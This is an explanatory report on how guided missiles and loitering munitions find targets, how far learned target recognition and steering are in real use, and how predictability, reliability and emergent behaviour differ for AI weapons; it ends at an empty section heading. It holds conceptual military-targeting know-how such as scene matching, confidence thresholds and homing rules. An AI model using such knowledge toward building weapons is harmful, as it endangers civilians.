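# Unpredicted behaviour in AI-guided missiles and munitions, and the reliability of learned targeting

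## How guided weapons find targets, and what machine learning changes

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb or armed drone that corrects its course after launch. Guidance turns sensor readings into steering commands. For most of the history of these weapons, engineers wrote guidance as rules, such as comparing a measurement with a stored value and steering by the difference. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems*, a survey for the US Department of Defense, Chakour (2022) described conventional weapons as mostly automated systems that run on a "preprogrammed set of rules", and called applying artificial intelligence to weapons a major research trend of the previous ten years.

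Much of that research uses machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of following steps written by a programmer. Developers have put it, or say they have put it, into missiles and into loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Engineers can read a written rule and work out what the weapon will do in a given case, but a trained model has no such rules to read. They therefore have to rely much more heavily on testing to predict what it will do in given conditions.

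### A cruise missile's flight in order

A cruise missile is a pilotless jet aircraft that carries a warhead. For the US Navy's Tomahawk, a well-documented example, a planner prepares a route and a set of maps, which the crew loads shortly before launch.

**Launch.** The missile carries an inertial navigation system, whose gyroscopes and accelerometers measure turning and acceleration. A computer adds up these measurements to estimate position. The estimate needs a correct starting point, and *Navigation at APL* (Henderson, Devereux and Thompson, 2010) lists two tasks for the start of a mission: aligning the inertial system and locking the GPS receiver onto satellite signals.

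**Navigation to the area.** An inertial navigation system estimates position by adding up measurements, so their errors add up too. A constant accelerometer error of 0.001 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by about 180 metres after ten minutes (half the error times the time squared). Henderson and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to pair the inertial system with GPS because the two have opposite weaknesses. The inertial system is extremely accurate over short periods, and GPS corrects its long-term drift. The Tomahawk can also compare the height of the ground below with a stored elevation map, or a camera picture with a stored one.

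**Search.** A weapon has to search for a target that may have moved since it was last seen, such as a ship or a launcher truck. A missile aimed at a bridge can skip this stage because a map gives the bridge's location. The seeker, which is the sensor and processor in the missile's nose, finds and follows the target in the last part of the flight. It scans the area and picks out things that differ from their background, such as a strong radar echo or a warm shape in a cold field.

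Target recognition software identifies what kind of object the sensor has detected. In older weapons, it compares a measured feature with a stored description. An anti-radar missile, for instance, searches for a radio emission of a listed type.

In final homing, the guidance system steers the weapon into the object its seeker is tracking. Sailors know that if another ship stays on the same bearing as it gets closer, the two ships will collide. Proportional navigation, the classic guidance rule, uses the same principle. The weapon turns at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating, until that line stops rotating.

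### Scene matching, an automation made of rules

The Tomahawk's camera comparison system is called the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator, or DSMAC. It shows how much a weapon can do with pictures and no machine learning. Irani and Christ, whose laboratory had helped design the system, described it in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994).

Weeks or months before a flight, an analyst chooses a scene from reconnaissance photographs. Software lowers the resolution, removes the local average brightness, and turns every pixel black or white according to whether that spot is darker or brighter than its surroundings. The result is the map. As the missile nears the scene, its video camera takes a series of frames of the ground below, and the onboard processor gives them the same treatment. It then lays each frame over the map at every possible position and counts the pixels that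 agree:

match at a position = pixels that agree there ÷ pixels in the frame

Two unrelated black-and-white pictures agree on about half their pixels, so wrong positions score somewhere near 50 per cent and the right one should score higher. Because a wrong position sometimes scores highest by chance, DSMAC Block II takes at least three frames and checks the three winning positions against the missile's known speed, height and attitude. If at least two are consistent, the best-matching frame supplies the correction; otherwise, the system makes none. The later Block IIA shifts the results of successive frames to allow for the missile's motion and adds them together, which can reveal a true position that no single frame shows.

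If this system reports a wrong position on a test flight, an engineer can use the recorded frames to redo the count by hand, see which pixels agreed, check whether the vote passed, and perhaps find that a shadow had moved since the photograph was taken. The engineer can do this because each step has a documented purpose and a person set each threshold. For the same reason, planners can predict problems before launch. They model how the match changes when shadows vanish at night or trees lose their leaves, and they specify the conditions under which a map is good enough to use.

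Those forecasts were often wrong. Irani and Christ report that, for one scene, the model predicted that geometric distortion would reduce the match by an average of 2 per cent, but flight data put the loss at 8. The model also gave every pixel at least an even chance of coming out the right colour, but in flight the pixels for some patches of ground came out wrong every time. A rule-based system can therefore surprise its makers too. But because the system followed rules, the two engineers could split the shortfall into named causes, see that the model had overstated one loss and understated another, and identify which part of the model needed work.

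DSMAC finds only the missile's own position and does not identify the target. If the building at the planned coordinates has become a clinic since the photograph was taken, the pixel count cannot show this change.

### Where learning enters

Chakour usefully separates artificial intelligence in perception from artificial intelligence in guidance and control. A weapon can use machine learning to recognise its target or to determine how it moves.

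Learned recognition starts with pictures that people have labelled with names such as "launcher truck", "lorry" or "bus". The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic containing up to many millions of adjustable numbers, known as weights. Training software repeatedly feeds in a picture, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which features identify a launcher, so the network may rely on the long tube on its back, on the tyre tracks behind it, or on something no one would think to name.

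Developers test the finished model on labelled pictures held back from training, called the test data. If it labels 950 out of 1,000 correctly, its measured accuracy is 95 per cent. That figure applies to pictures like those in the test data. It is a poor guide to how the model will perform with a season, a camera angle or a type of vehicle missing from the developers' pictures.

Makers often quote the size of the training set. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of artificial intelligence, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examine one such claim, about a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They point out that this is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary film and computer frame rates, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon likely to kill the people in the vehicles it hits. The question is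 fair, but hours of footage may not be the right measure either, because a network could learn more from ten thousand pictures of a hundred different places than from a million pictures of one firing range.

A recognition model usually gives a confidence score for each possible label. For a vehicle in a field, it might produce 0.83 for launcher truck, 0.12 for lorry and 0.05 for bus. A designer can set a threshold, say 0.8, below which the weapon does not treat the object as a target. But the scores come from the same weights as the label, and can be wrong along with it. A score of 0.83 means "right about five times in six" only if someone has checked, on test data, that answers with that score are right about that often. The scores are also commonly made to add up to one across a fixed list of labels. The model then has to divide them among those labels even when the object is something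 else, such as a combine harvester, unless the designers have included a "none of these" option.

Machine learning can also control movement, through a policy, which is a trained function that maps what a system senses to what it does next. Proportional navigation also maps sensing to steering, but an engineer can derive it on paper from the geometry of a collision. A policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which the software tries manoeuvres in a simulator, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring manoeuvres more likely. The designers choose the score and the simulator, but not the manoeuvres. Wood and colleagues give an example from piloted aviation, the German firm Helsing's Centaur software, which flew a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a second Gripen flown by a pilot, while a human supervised on board.

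A weapon can have learned target recognition without learned steering, or the reverse. If a missile combines learned recognition with a hand-written homing rule, training affects what it steers towards, but the steering remains as traceable as it was on older missiles. If a learned policy does the steering, training also affects the path. People call both kinds "AI-guided missiles", but they need different tests.

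### Frozen networks and learning in flight

The word "learning" suggests a missile that changes its mind on the way. That is normally a misreading. Developers train the network first, then freeze it: they fix the weights and load the fixed copy into the weapon. From then on the network is a piece of arithmetic like any other. Feed it the same pixels twice and the same scores come out twice. (Some software draws random numbers on purpose, and some processors add figures up in varying order, so engineers who want exact repeats have to arrange for them. If the software keeps a memory of earlier frames, "the same input" has to include those frames.)

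Definitions in this field do little to clarify when a system learns. Wood and colleagues, for example, adopt one under which an artificial intelligence system can "learn from data, improve its own behaviour", but it does not specify when this happens. They also quote Helsing's statement that its software can learn decades of virtual air combat experience in 24 hours. That experience comes from a simulator, before the flight.

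A weapon can adjust to conditions without changing the rules it follows, and older weapons do. DSMAC's camera changes its exposure so that the picture stays usable by day and by night, but the rule that sets the exposure stays the same. Similarly, a neural network can follow a moving truck from frame to frame without any change to its weights.

If a missile learned in flight, its network's weights would change between launch and impact, and the function guiding it to the target would differ from the one the developers tested. Two missiles from the same batch could come to behave differently after different flights, and an investigator would need the weights from the last moment before impact, which the explosion tends to destroy. Freezing the weights removes these problems. Retraining between missions brings back a milder version of the first problem, because the retrained network is a new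 function and the old test results do not automatically apply to it.

Freezing a network's weights does not make a weapon's behaviour foreseeable. The network would repeat its answer if shown the same picture, but a camera in flight never delivers exactly the same pixels twice, and engineers cannot infer the network's answer on the next picture from that repeatability. Repeatability helps most after a failure. If the recorded input survives, engineers can replay it and reproduce the error, though they may still be unable to say which feature of the picture caused it.

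### Three tasks that reports run together

News reports use the term "AI targeting" for software that does quite different jobs, and who or what chooses the target depends on which job the software does.

The simplest task is tracking a target that a person has already identified. An operator marks a truck on a video screen, and the seeker keeps the weapon on course towards it even if the truck drives off or the radio link drops. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian investigation, describes systems of this kind on Russian drones, and Wood and colleagues note that Ukrainian firms sell them as an answer to jamming. The software's typical mistake is to switch from the marked truck to the one beside it.

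A weapon can also choose individual targets within limits the operator sets, such as a zone, a time and a class of target. This makes it an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because once activated it identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This does not require machine learning. Wood and colleagues point out that anti-radar and anti-ship missiles have long selected their own targets within preset limits. A system with what they call full mission autonomy goes further, taking a broad goal and working out its own plan of attack.

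Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that only one step separates homing on a chosen target from searching an area without an operator, and that existing hardware and software make that step possible. Its evidence about particular Russian weapons comes largely from one side in a war, so it needs to be treated with care. The technical point is plausible because software that classifies vehicles is not hard to combine with software that follows them. Molfar also claims that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter much, because the weapons are cheap and numerous. That holds only if an error does nothing worse than waste a drone. At that rate, about twenty-five of every hundred drones launched would make an error, and some would hit empty fields, but others might hit a bus. Low prices increase the danger to bystanders because they lead to more launches.

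In the remaining job, software away from the weapon sifts intelligence and proposes targets to staff officers, who decide what to strike and with which weapon. The reports about artificial intelligence in the United States' war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, concern this kind of software, specifically Palantir's Maven Smart System. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources and runs Claude, a language model from Anthropic. A US Central Command spokesman told Manson that such tools do the initial screening of data so that human analysts can concentrate on verification. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), citing the Washington Post and its unnamed sources, adds that the system generated hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance.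 US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These reports are not evidence that any missile in that war used a trained model to recognise its target.

In the worst strike of the campaign, a Tomahawk hit an elementary school in the town of Minab on the first day and killed 175 people, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. The article, drawing on the New York Times, reports that investigators believe officers produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence. A partition had separated the school from the neighbouring military base in 2016, but the databases still listed the site as an active target. If the investigators are right, the error was in the target list. The missile went where its crew had sent it, and a more predictable one would have hit the same building. It is unclear whether software helped put or keep the school on the list; Craig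 Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, said that nobody could yet rule it out.

A trained model that mistakes a school for a barracks will make the same error in an analyst's software as in a seeker, but when the software only proposes targets, a person can check them before anyone fires. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. How well that safeguard works depends on how much time they have to check. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting with artificial intelligence may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Molfar Intelligence Institute cites a 2025 study of this risk by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. When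 recommendations come too fast to examine, the operator confirms them without judging them, and software that only proposes targets then works much like an autonomous weapon, even though a person still legally makes the final decision.

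## Which weapons use learned guidance, and how good the evidence is

Governments announce when a missile enters service, and its buyers, price and test shots usually become public eventually. But governments rarely reveal whether its software learned from examples or follows rules that engineers wrote. Some weapons with long public records may therefore contain no trained model, and there is almost no public record for the weapons with the boldest claims about artificial intelligence.

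The evidence for learned guidance comes in four grades. Some weapons are in service, and their makers or users have described what they do. Others have performed in a demonstration. For others, the only evidence is a claim by a government or manufacturer. Some learned guidance exists only in simulation.

### In service

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, picks its own targets by fixed rules. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes that Harpy has been in the field since the 1990s and can attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. Radar pulses have a measurable frequency and rhythm, so engineers can specify which kinds of radar count as targets. People set that list and the search area beforehand, and the software picks the particular radar. Harpy is therefore fully autonomous, but its users still know that it will attack only a listed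 radar transmitting in the area. They do not know what will be near that radar, because Harpy's radio receiver cannot detect buildings such as hospitals.

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, has a fuller public record. Lockheed Martin developed it from an existing cruise missile with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It became operational on US Air Force B-1 bombers in December 2018, on US Navy Super Hornet fighters in November 2019, and with Australia's air force in September 2026.

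The crew gives the missile a route and a target before launch and can send updates during the flight. The software takes over for the search, using ships' radio emissions and an infrared image to identify the assigned vessel among those in the area. It then steers the missile toward a particular part of that ship.

In the first flight test, in August 2013, the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance and then switched to its own guidance. Its sensors detected all three ships in the target area, and it hit the assigned one, a moving, unmanned vessel 79 metres long. The missile carried an inert warhead. Later flights included one in August 2017 by a missile in its production configuration and one that December against several targets. Each missile costs more than three million dollars, so few have been fired in tests.

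The accounts of these flights come from Lockheed Martin and the services that bought the missile. They are good evidence that LRASM can find a moving ship and tell it from two others on a test range, but weaker evidence that it can find a target by itself without precise intelligence, because the crew in the 2013 test had already assigned the ship.

The published flights also don't show how the software tells ships apart. According to public descriptions, the missile uses artificial intelligence to locate enemy ships and avoid neutral ones in crowded waters, and its infrared seeker uses automatic scene and target matching. That phrase fits a comparison with stored images, like the Tomahawk's, at least as well as it fits a trained network. The programme began in 2009, three years before neural networks started to dominate research on image recognition. Lockheed Martin could have added a neural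 network since, but the published flights would look the same whether or not it had.

### Homing without a link in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine has given both sides a practical reason to put more software on board drones, because jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. According to *Without GPS and constant communication*, based on interviews by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the operator usually guides the drone to the target's area, and if the link then fails, the software finds the target in the camera picture and steers the rest of the way. One expert told UNN that people still choose the area because a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own may make an error along the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians.

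UNN's article contains two accounts of how much the software chooses. In one, artificial intelligence helps select and recognise the target in practically every long-range drone strike on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian units show. On this account, a drone could also carry a database of images of tanks and other vehicles and carry out its task independently. In the other, artificial intelligence cannot yet decide which vehicle to attack, and only steers the drone towards whatever best matches a stored picture. Both accounts may be true of different drones. The strike videos cannot show which account applies, because a hit looks the same whether an operator marked the truck just before the link failed or the software picked it out of a column.

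It is also unclear from the interviews how much of this software is learned. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares camera images with examples that people loaded earlier. That description might loosely fit a network trained on such examples, but it would also fit plain image matching. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, said her company compares the camera view with a map to make the final correction, as the Tomahawk's scene matching does. She wants a human to make the final decision, but a person can do that only by approving the target or area before the link is lost.

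The Russian weapons in Molfar Intelligence Institute's study fall into more than one grade. The Kh-101 cruise missile, which Russia has fired at Ukraine, corrects its position by scene matching. Molfar identifies the missile's onboard processor as an Intel 386, a 1980s chip design, running at about 25 megahertz. A processor that slow can compare stored pictures but could hardly run a modern recognition network in flight, so an accurate Kh-101 strike is not evidence of learned targeting.

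Molfar says that a newer navigation module on the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones does use artificial intelligence. The module works out where the drone is from what its camera sees. An error in this software could still send a drone into the wrong building, but the software does not decide what counts as a target.

Molfar relies on Ukrainian intelligence reports for its claims about Russian drones and cruise missiles that search for and select targets by themselves, and adds some circumstantial evidence. In 2023 a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros told the defence ministry that he was discussing a guidance system for small drones with a software team. A researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology was later named on patents for automatic recognition of military vehicles. Talks and patents show what people wanted to build, but many patents never become products.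 Molfar also describes the weapons inconsistently, as already choosing targets in its subtitle but only going to do so in the summary underneath. Ukrainian intelligence has better access to Russian wreckage than almost anyone, so its reports deserve attention, but it belongs to one side in the war and has reasons to stress the threat. Its reports should be treated as claims until someone publishes evidence from a particular weapon.

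### The ALMA demonstration

In January 2026, a small drone flying over a snow-covered test range in Sweden found several objects. Its software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The drone came from ALMA, a loitering munition programme at BAE Systems Bofors, and the software came from Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala.

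TechRadar gives an unusually clear account of what people did and what the software did. People set the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stayed continuously connected but did not step in. Within those limits, the software detected the objects, identified them, worked out their positions and chose which one to strike. The account is less clear about how the software ranked them. To choose the "most valuable" object, it needed a scale of value that people must have supplied, perhaps as a written list of vehicle types or perhaps through the training examples. A written list would make the ranking as easy to check as Harpy's list of radars, even if the software had learned to recognise the objects.

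One successful flight shows that the software can work, but not how often it would succeed. A vehicle on snow is probably easier to pick out than one under trees. TechRadar concludes that detection, ranking and targeting can run on a small aircraft without a data link. The software ran on board, but the link stayed up throughout, so the flight did not test what happens when a drone is cut off and nobody can stop it.

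BAE Systems Bofors's release about the three-day event in Karlskoga describes a gathering of about 20 start-ups and technology companies. As TechRadar points out, it does not mention the strike, so it does not confirm the most important part of the story. The company may have preferred not to advertise a drone that chose its own target.

### North Korea's claims

North Korea tested a tactical cruise missile on 26 May 2026, together with a ballistic missile and artillery rockets. According to KCNA, the state news agency, as reported in The Korea Herald's *North Korea touts AI-guided tactical weapons in latest missile tests*, the cruise missile combines terrain matching and "ultraprecision autonomous navigation" with an "AI terminal guidance function", and can hit targets up to 100 kilometres away. If this is accurate, people choose the target area and the route, and AI is used only in the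 last part of the flight.

Analysts interpreted that phrase differently. *North Korea tests AI-guided missiles and artillery rockets designed for modern warfare* (Jack Kim, Reuters, 2026) quotes two of them. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies took it to mean that the missile uses artificial intelligence to recognise the target and guide itself there. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification thought it was probably an upgrade of existing digital guidance with automatic target recognition added, and said that nobody could verify its sophistication from the report. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University told The Korea Herald that the phrase suggested an effort to improve evasion as well as accuracy. These readings imply different software, because a missile could combine learned target recognition with conventional steering, but better evasion would have to involve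 the steering.

NK Insider's *Tactical weapons test signals more complex threats on the Korean peninsula* cautions that terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "ultra-precision" are common in North Korean military propaganda. Its author, Kim Taesung, thinks any artificial intelligence is more likely to recognise targets or make a late course correction than to make independent decisions in battle. He also cites the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which believes North Korea has a real ambition to put artificial intelligence into its weapons but faces significant technical hurdles in making it reliable.

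South Korea's tracking figures cannot be used to check how any cruise missile performed. Its military assessed the launches as short-range ballistic missiles and rockets, according to NK Insider, and *North Korea tests new missile launch system* (Mazumdaru, 2026) reports its estimate that the missiles flew about 80 kilometres. Neither account says Seoul confirmed a cruise missile launch. One may well have flown, since cruise missiles travel low and are hard for radar to follow.

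North Korea then made a larger claim about an intermediate-range ballistic missile that it fired on 3 October from the Wonsan area on its east coast. *NK leader's sister says intermediate-range strategic missile was launched during firing drill* (2026), a Yonhap report in The Korea Times, paraphrases a statement by Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, that the missile contained artificial intelligence and could change its flight path at low altitude. She concluded that there was "no way to avoid this attack".

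Later reports linked the two parts of Kim Yo-jong's claim. AFP's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (New Vision, 2026) says that artificial intelligence allows the missile to change its path. Outlook India cites state media as describing a guidance system based on artificial intelligence that altered the path in real time. Pyongyang may have meant this, but Kim Yo-jong did not explain what the software does. The Korea Times also reports that the missile has at least four flight modes, which can be set to suit its purpose and target. Such modes are ordinary written rules, and they could produce the "wave-like" path she praised without any learning.

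South and North Korea disagree about how far the missile flew. South Korea's military measured more than 700 kilometres, while Outlook India, which misdates the launch by two days, reports a North Korean claim of about 1,000. Kim Yo-jong said that the distances announced in Seoul and Tokyo exposed the limits of their tracking, and that they lost track of such missiles from the first "skip points" of the wavy path. The Times of Israel's *North Korea says it tested intermediate-range, AI-assisted ballistic missile* notes that she offered no evidence. South Korea's defence ministry replied that South Korean and US defences could easily detect and intercept the missile. That is also an assessment, since there is no report that anyone tried to intercept it. Even perfect tracking of the missile's path would not reveal whether a trained policy or a stored programme had produced it.

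KCNA also published the coordinates of the impact point, to a precision of roughly 30 centimetres. Hong Min told AFP that this expressed confidence. The precision of the coordinates does not show how close the missile landed to its aim point. A missile aimed at fixed coordinates also does not need to recognise a target.

News.at's *Nordkorea feuerte KI-gesteuerte Rakete ab* ("North Korea fired AI-guided missile") reports that Hong Sung-pyo of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs thought it too early to judge the claims. He considered North Korean missile technology not very advanced compared with that of the leading military powers, and told AFP that artificial intelligence can mainly help with target information and launch operations. If that is its role here, much of the AI could run on computers on the ground, and calling the weapon "a missile that uses AI" would be misleading.

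Some manufacturers' claims give outsiders more to examine. The maker of the South Korean anti-tank missile that Wood and colleagues discuss has at least given a figure for the missile's training data, and an inspector could ask to see the frames. North Korea has published nothing comparable about either missile.

### Learned interceptor control in simulation

Most of these weapons, real or claimed, would use learning to recognise something. There is even less evidence for learned steering in missiles than for learned recognition. Some of the most recent work on learned steering concerns interceptors, missiles that destroy other missiles by colliding with them.

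Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, studied flight control, the system that moves a missile's fins to carry out steering commands. The commands came from proportional navigation, the classic homing rule. Gaudet compared a conventional autopilot with two policies trained by reinforcement learning, one that replaced the autopilot and one that only adjusted its settings.

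The full policy, the adjusted autopilot and the conventional autopilot performed about equally well under ideal conditions. When the aerodynamics differed from the design assumptions or the target dodged, the full policy intercepted most often and the conventional autopilot least often. All the tests took place in a simulator, and Gaudet assumed that every system knew the target's relative velocity exactly, which a real interceptor has to estimate. The comparison between systems is still fair, but the success rates are a poor forecast of real interceptions.

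In *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*, Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026) used a learned policy for a narrower task, estimating how quickly a target's acceleration was changing. A standard tracking filter then used the estimate. This raised the interception rate, most of all against difficult manoeuvres, but the result again comes from simulation. They left the filter's standard equations unchanged, which they say simplifies certification for flight.

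Both papers report that the policies coped with manoeuvres missing from their training. But the new manoeuvres came from the same simulator, so they could not reveal errors in the simulator itself. Neither paper's summary of its results mentions a flight. Gaudet writes that most deployed interceptors of the type he studied use a conventional autopilot, with settings that engineers work out in advance for a range of speeds and altitudes, which suggests that learned control is not yet normal.

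### What outsiders cannot establish

For most of these weapons, nobody outside the programme can say whether the seeker contains a trained network. The term "automatic target recognition" doesn't settle it, because it predates modern machine learning and covers both hand-written matching and neural networks. A navy with a good trained seeker has strong reason to keep it secret, while a government that wants to frighten its neighbours gains from announcing one it may not have. Public claims, or their absence, are therefore weak evidence of whether a weapon uses learned software.

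An old, slow processor in a weapon's wreckage, like the one Molfar describes in the Kh-101, almost rules out a large neural network. If the processor is fast and modern, the weapon could have run a network, but investigators would need the stored software to tell whether it did. Armies that recover that software intact seldom publish what they find.

A software update may be enough to let a drone choose its own target, such as a truck, without changing how it looks from outside. Even an accurate inspection of a drone captured in spring may therefore no longer describe that model by autumn.

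The record also leaves out most failures. Armies publish videos of hits, and companies describe demonstrations that worked, but a drone that loses its target and dives into an empty field usually leaves nothing to post. Without the number of attempts, published hits cannot show how often a weapon strikes what its operator intended.

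## Predictable, unforeseen, emergent and creative behaviour told apart

A full count of hits and misses would show how often a weapon succeeds, but not what it will do on its next flight over a particular town, which a commander also needs to know. People call a weapon "unpredictable" when either of these is uncertain, and also when it finds a clever route or dodges an interceptor. In its 2020 press release *Mystery Machines*, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) acknowledged that there was still "significant ambiguity" about what "predictable" means for an intelligent system.

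### Predictability, understandability and reliability

Holland Michel (2020) says in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study, that artificial intelligence should be predictable and understandable. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions, and understandability is how well they can follow why it does it.

A weapon can be predictable or explainable without being both. Suppose testers show a frozen network 10,000 pictures of one type of launcher truck, all taken on dry grass at noon, and it labels all but three correctly. They can predict its answer to the next such picture with great confidence without knowing which features it relies on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 position paper, lists unpredictable outputs and "black-box decisions" as separate dangers. Lawyers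 have not settled how much the missing explanation matters. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), from a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, opens by asking whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

A landmine has the opposite combination. Anyone can understand how it works, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses this example in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) to distinguish two senses of predictability. The narrow sense is knowing how a system works, which is close to Holland Michel's understandability. The broad sense is knowing the outcome of using it. Like the mine, an anti-radar weapon such as Harpy is predictable only in the narrow sense.

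The ICRC concludes that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them at a time and place their users do not know. Machine learning can also make how the weapon works unpredictable. Cummings (2026) writes that the vast majority of artificial intelligence in weapons still consists of written rules. If so, most of the unpredictability in today's autonomous weapons comes from their surroundings, and making the software easier to read would not remove it.

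Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it under stated conditions. A mine that always explodes under a certain weight is highly reliable, even if nobody knows who its victims will be. Shells can be unreliable but predictable, if the army knows that one in ten will fail to explode. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military artificial intelligence, includes reliability and predictability among the dimensions of transparency. That grouping can mislead, because a network may be very reliable even if nobody can see how it works.

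Some definitions also mix predictability with success. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told diplomats that a predictable weapon behaves as expected within its task limits, "yielding the intended result". By that standard, a gun that always shoots ten metres to the left is unpredictable, even though a gunner could predict where it will hit. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, ask only "what will an AI system do?" and apply the question to both correct and incorrect outcomes. Their definition works better for weapons because it does not depend on whether anyone wants the outcome.

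Whether a behaviour counts as predictable also depends on who is judging it. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) points out that predictability and understandability vary with the surroundings and with what the people involved are able to understand, so not everyone can measure them in the same way. For example, the manufacturer's engineers may know that a seeker performs poorly at dusk when the officer who launches the missile does not.

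In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe predictability as a spectrum and add that a machine's hardware and software limit how much it can surprise people. A drone with enough battery to fly 40 kilometres will not hit a target 100 kilometres away, whatever its neural network does.

### Repeatable but unforeseeable, random but predictable

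A short calculation shows how something can be exactly repeatable, as a frozen network is, and still be hard to foresee. Take a number between 0 and 1, apply the rule below, and put the answer back in as the new x:

next x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

If x starts at 0.300, it is always about 0.043 after ten rounds, but if it starts at 0.301, it is about 0.620. No step is random or hard to follow. But someone who knows only that x starts at "about 0.30" cannot predict whether it will end near the bottom of the range or well past the middle.

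A homing weapon also has a feedback loop, because each picture affects the steering and the steering affects the next picture. Guidance engineers try to make small differences shrink with each pass through the loop. Proportional navigation normally does this, so a weapon that a gust pushes off course steers back. Target recognition can still turn a small difference into a large one. If the attack threshold is 0.8, the weapon attacks a vehicle that scores 0.801 but flies on if a slightly different camera angle lowers the score to 0.799.

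Engineers cannot get round this by working out the network's answer to every possible picture. Even a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels can take 2^4096 forms, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Blanchard and colleagues also cite mathematical proofs, dating back to the 1950s, that limit what anyone can predict about artificial systems. The best known is Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for answering questions about the behaviour of every possible program. It does not directly apply to a network of fixed size that reads pictures of fixed size, because someone could in principle list all the inputs, but the list is far too long to check in practice.

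Random events, on the other hand, can produce a predictable total. Say a seeker wrongly marks 2 per cent of harmless vehicles as targets, and each error is independent of the others. Among 1,000 harmless vehicles it will make about 20 false alarms. The usual measure of spread, the standard deviation, is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

so the count will fall between about 11 and 29 roughly nineteen times in twenty. Nobody can say which vehicles will cause the alarms. The network itself need not contain anything random, since the chance comes from which vehicles drive past and in what light. This is the sense in which Wallach says that predictability comes in degrees, which in theory people can express as a probability.

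The forecast fails if the errors are not independent. A seeker might make no false alarms on nine days out of ten, then wrongly mark 200 of the 1,000 vehicles on the tenth, when it snows. The long-run rate is still 2 per cent, an average of 20 false alarms a day, but each day has either none or 200. Identical weapons have a similar problem because they share their faults. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warned that a fault present in every autonomous weapon of one type could cause large numbers to fail at once.

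### Emergent behaviour

In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo uses "emergent" for behaviour that arises from interactions between the parts of a system and that people cannot easily predict from the behaviour of those parts alone. His example is an ant colony, where thousands of ants build a complex nest through their individual work.

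Plenty of unforeseen behaviour is not emergent. If a missile dives early because its altimeter has stuck, the dive may surprise everyone, but it is not emergent because the fault lies in one part. If the altimeter, seeker and autopilot each pass their own tests but the missile repeatedly climbs and dives when they run together, that behaviour is emergent. Emergent behaviour can also be foreseen. The climbing and diving is still emergent after engineers have watched it fifty times and know exactly when it will start, because they learned this by watching the whole missile.

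The weapon may also interact with something outside itself. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions within a system, or between it and other autonomous systems, can create feedback loops and unintended risks. They think this may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

Trusilo argues that when drones coordinate in a swarm, each drone can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. For example, twelve survey drones might have to photograph four quarries, each flying to the nearest quarry that no other drone has taken. If one breaks down, a spare replaces it. The controller can count on getting all four sets of photographs without knowing which drone will take which. The ICRC is more worried about swarms, because the interactions between drones make the system immensely more complex and can produce unpredictable behaviour.

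Both could be right, because the gain Trusilo describes is in the result for the whole swarm, and one armed drone could still endanger a family living beside the road it happens to take. Trusilo also thinks a swarm of Halcon's Hunter 2-S drones would probably use its members in innovative ways, but he gives no measurements of how such a swarm behaves.

### Creative behaviour

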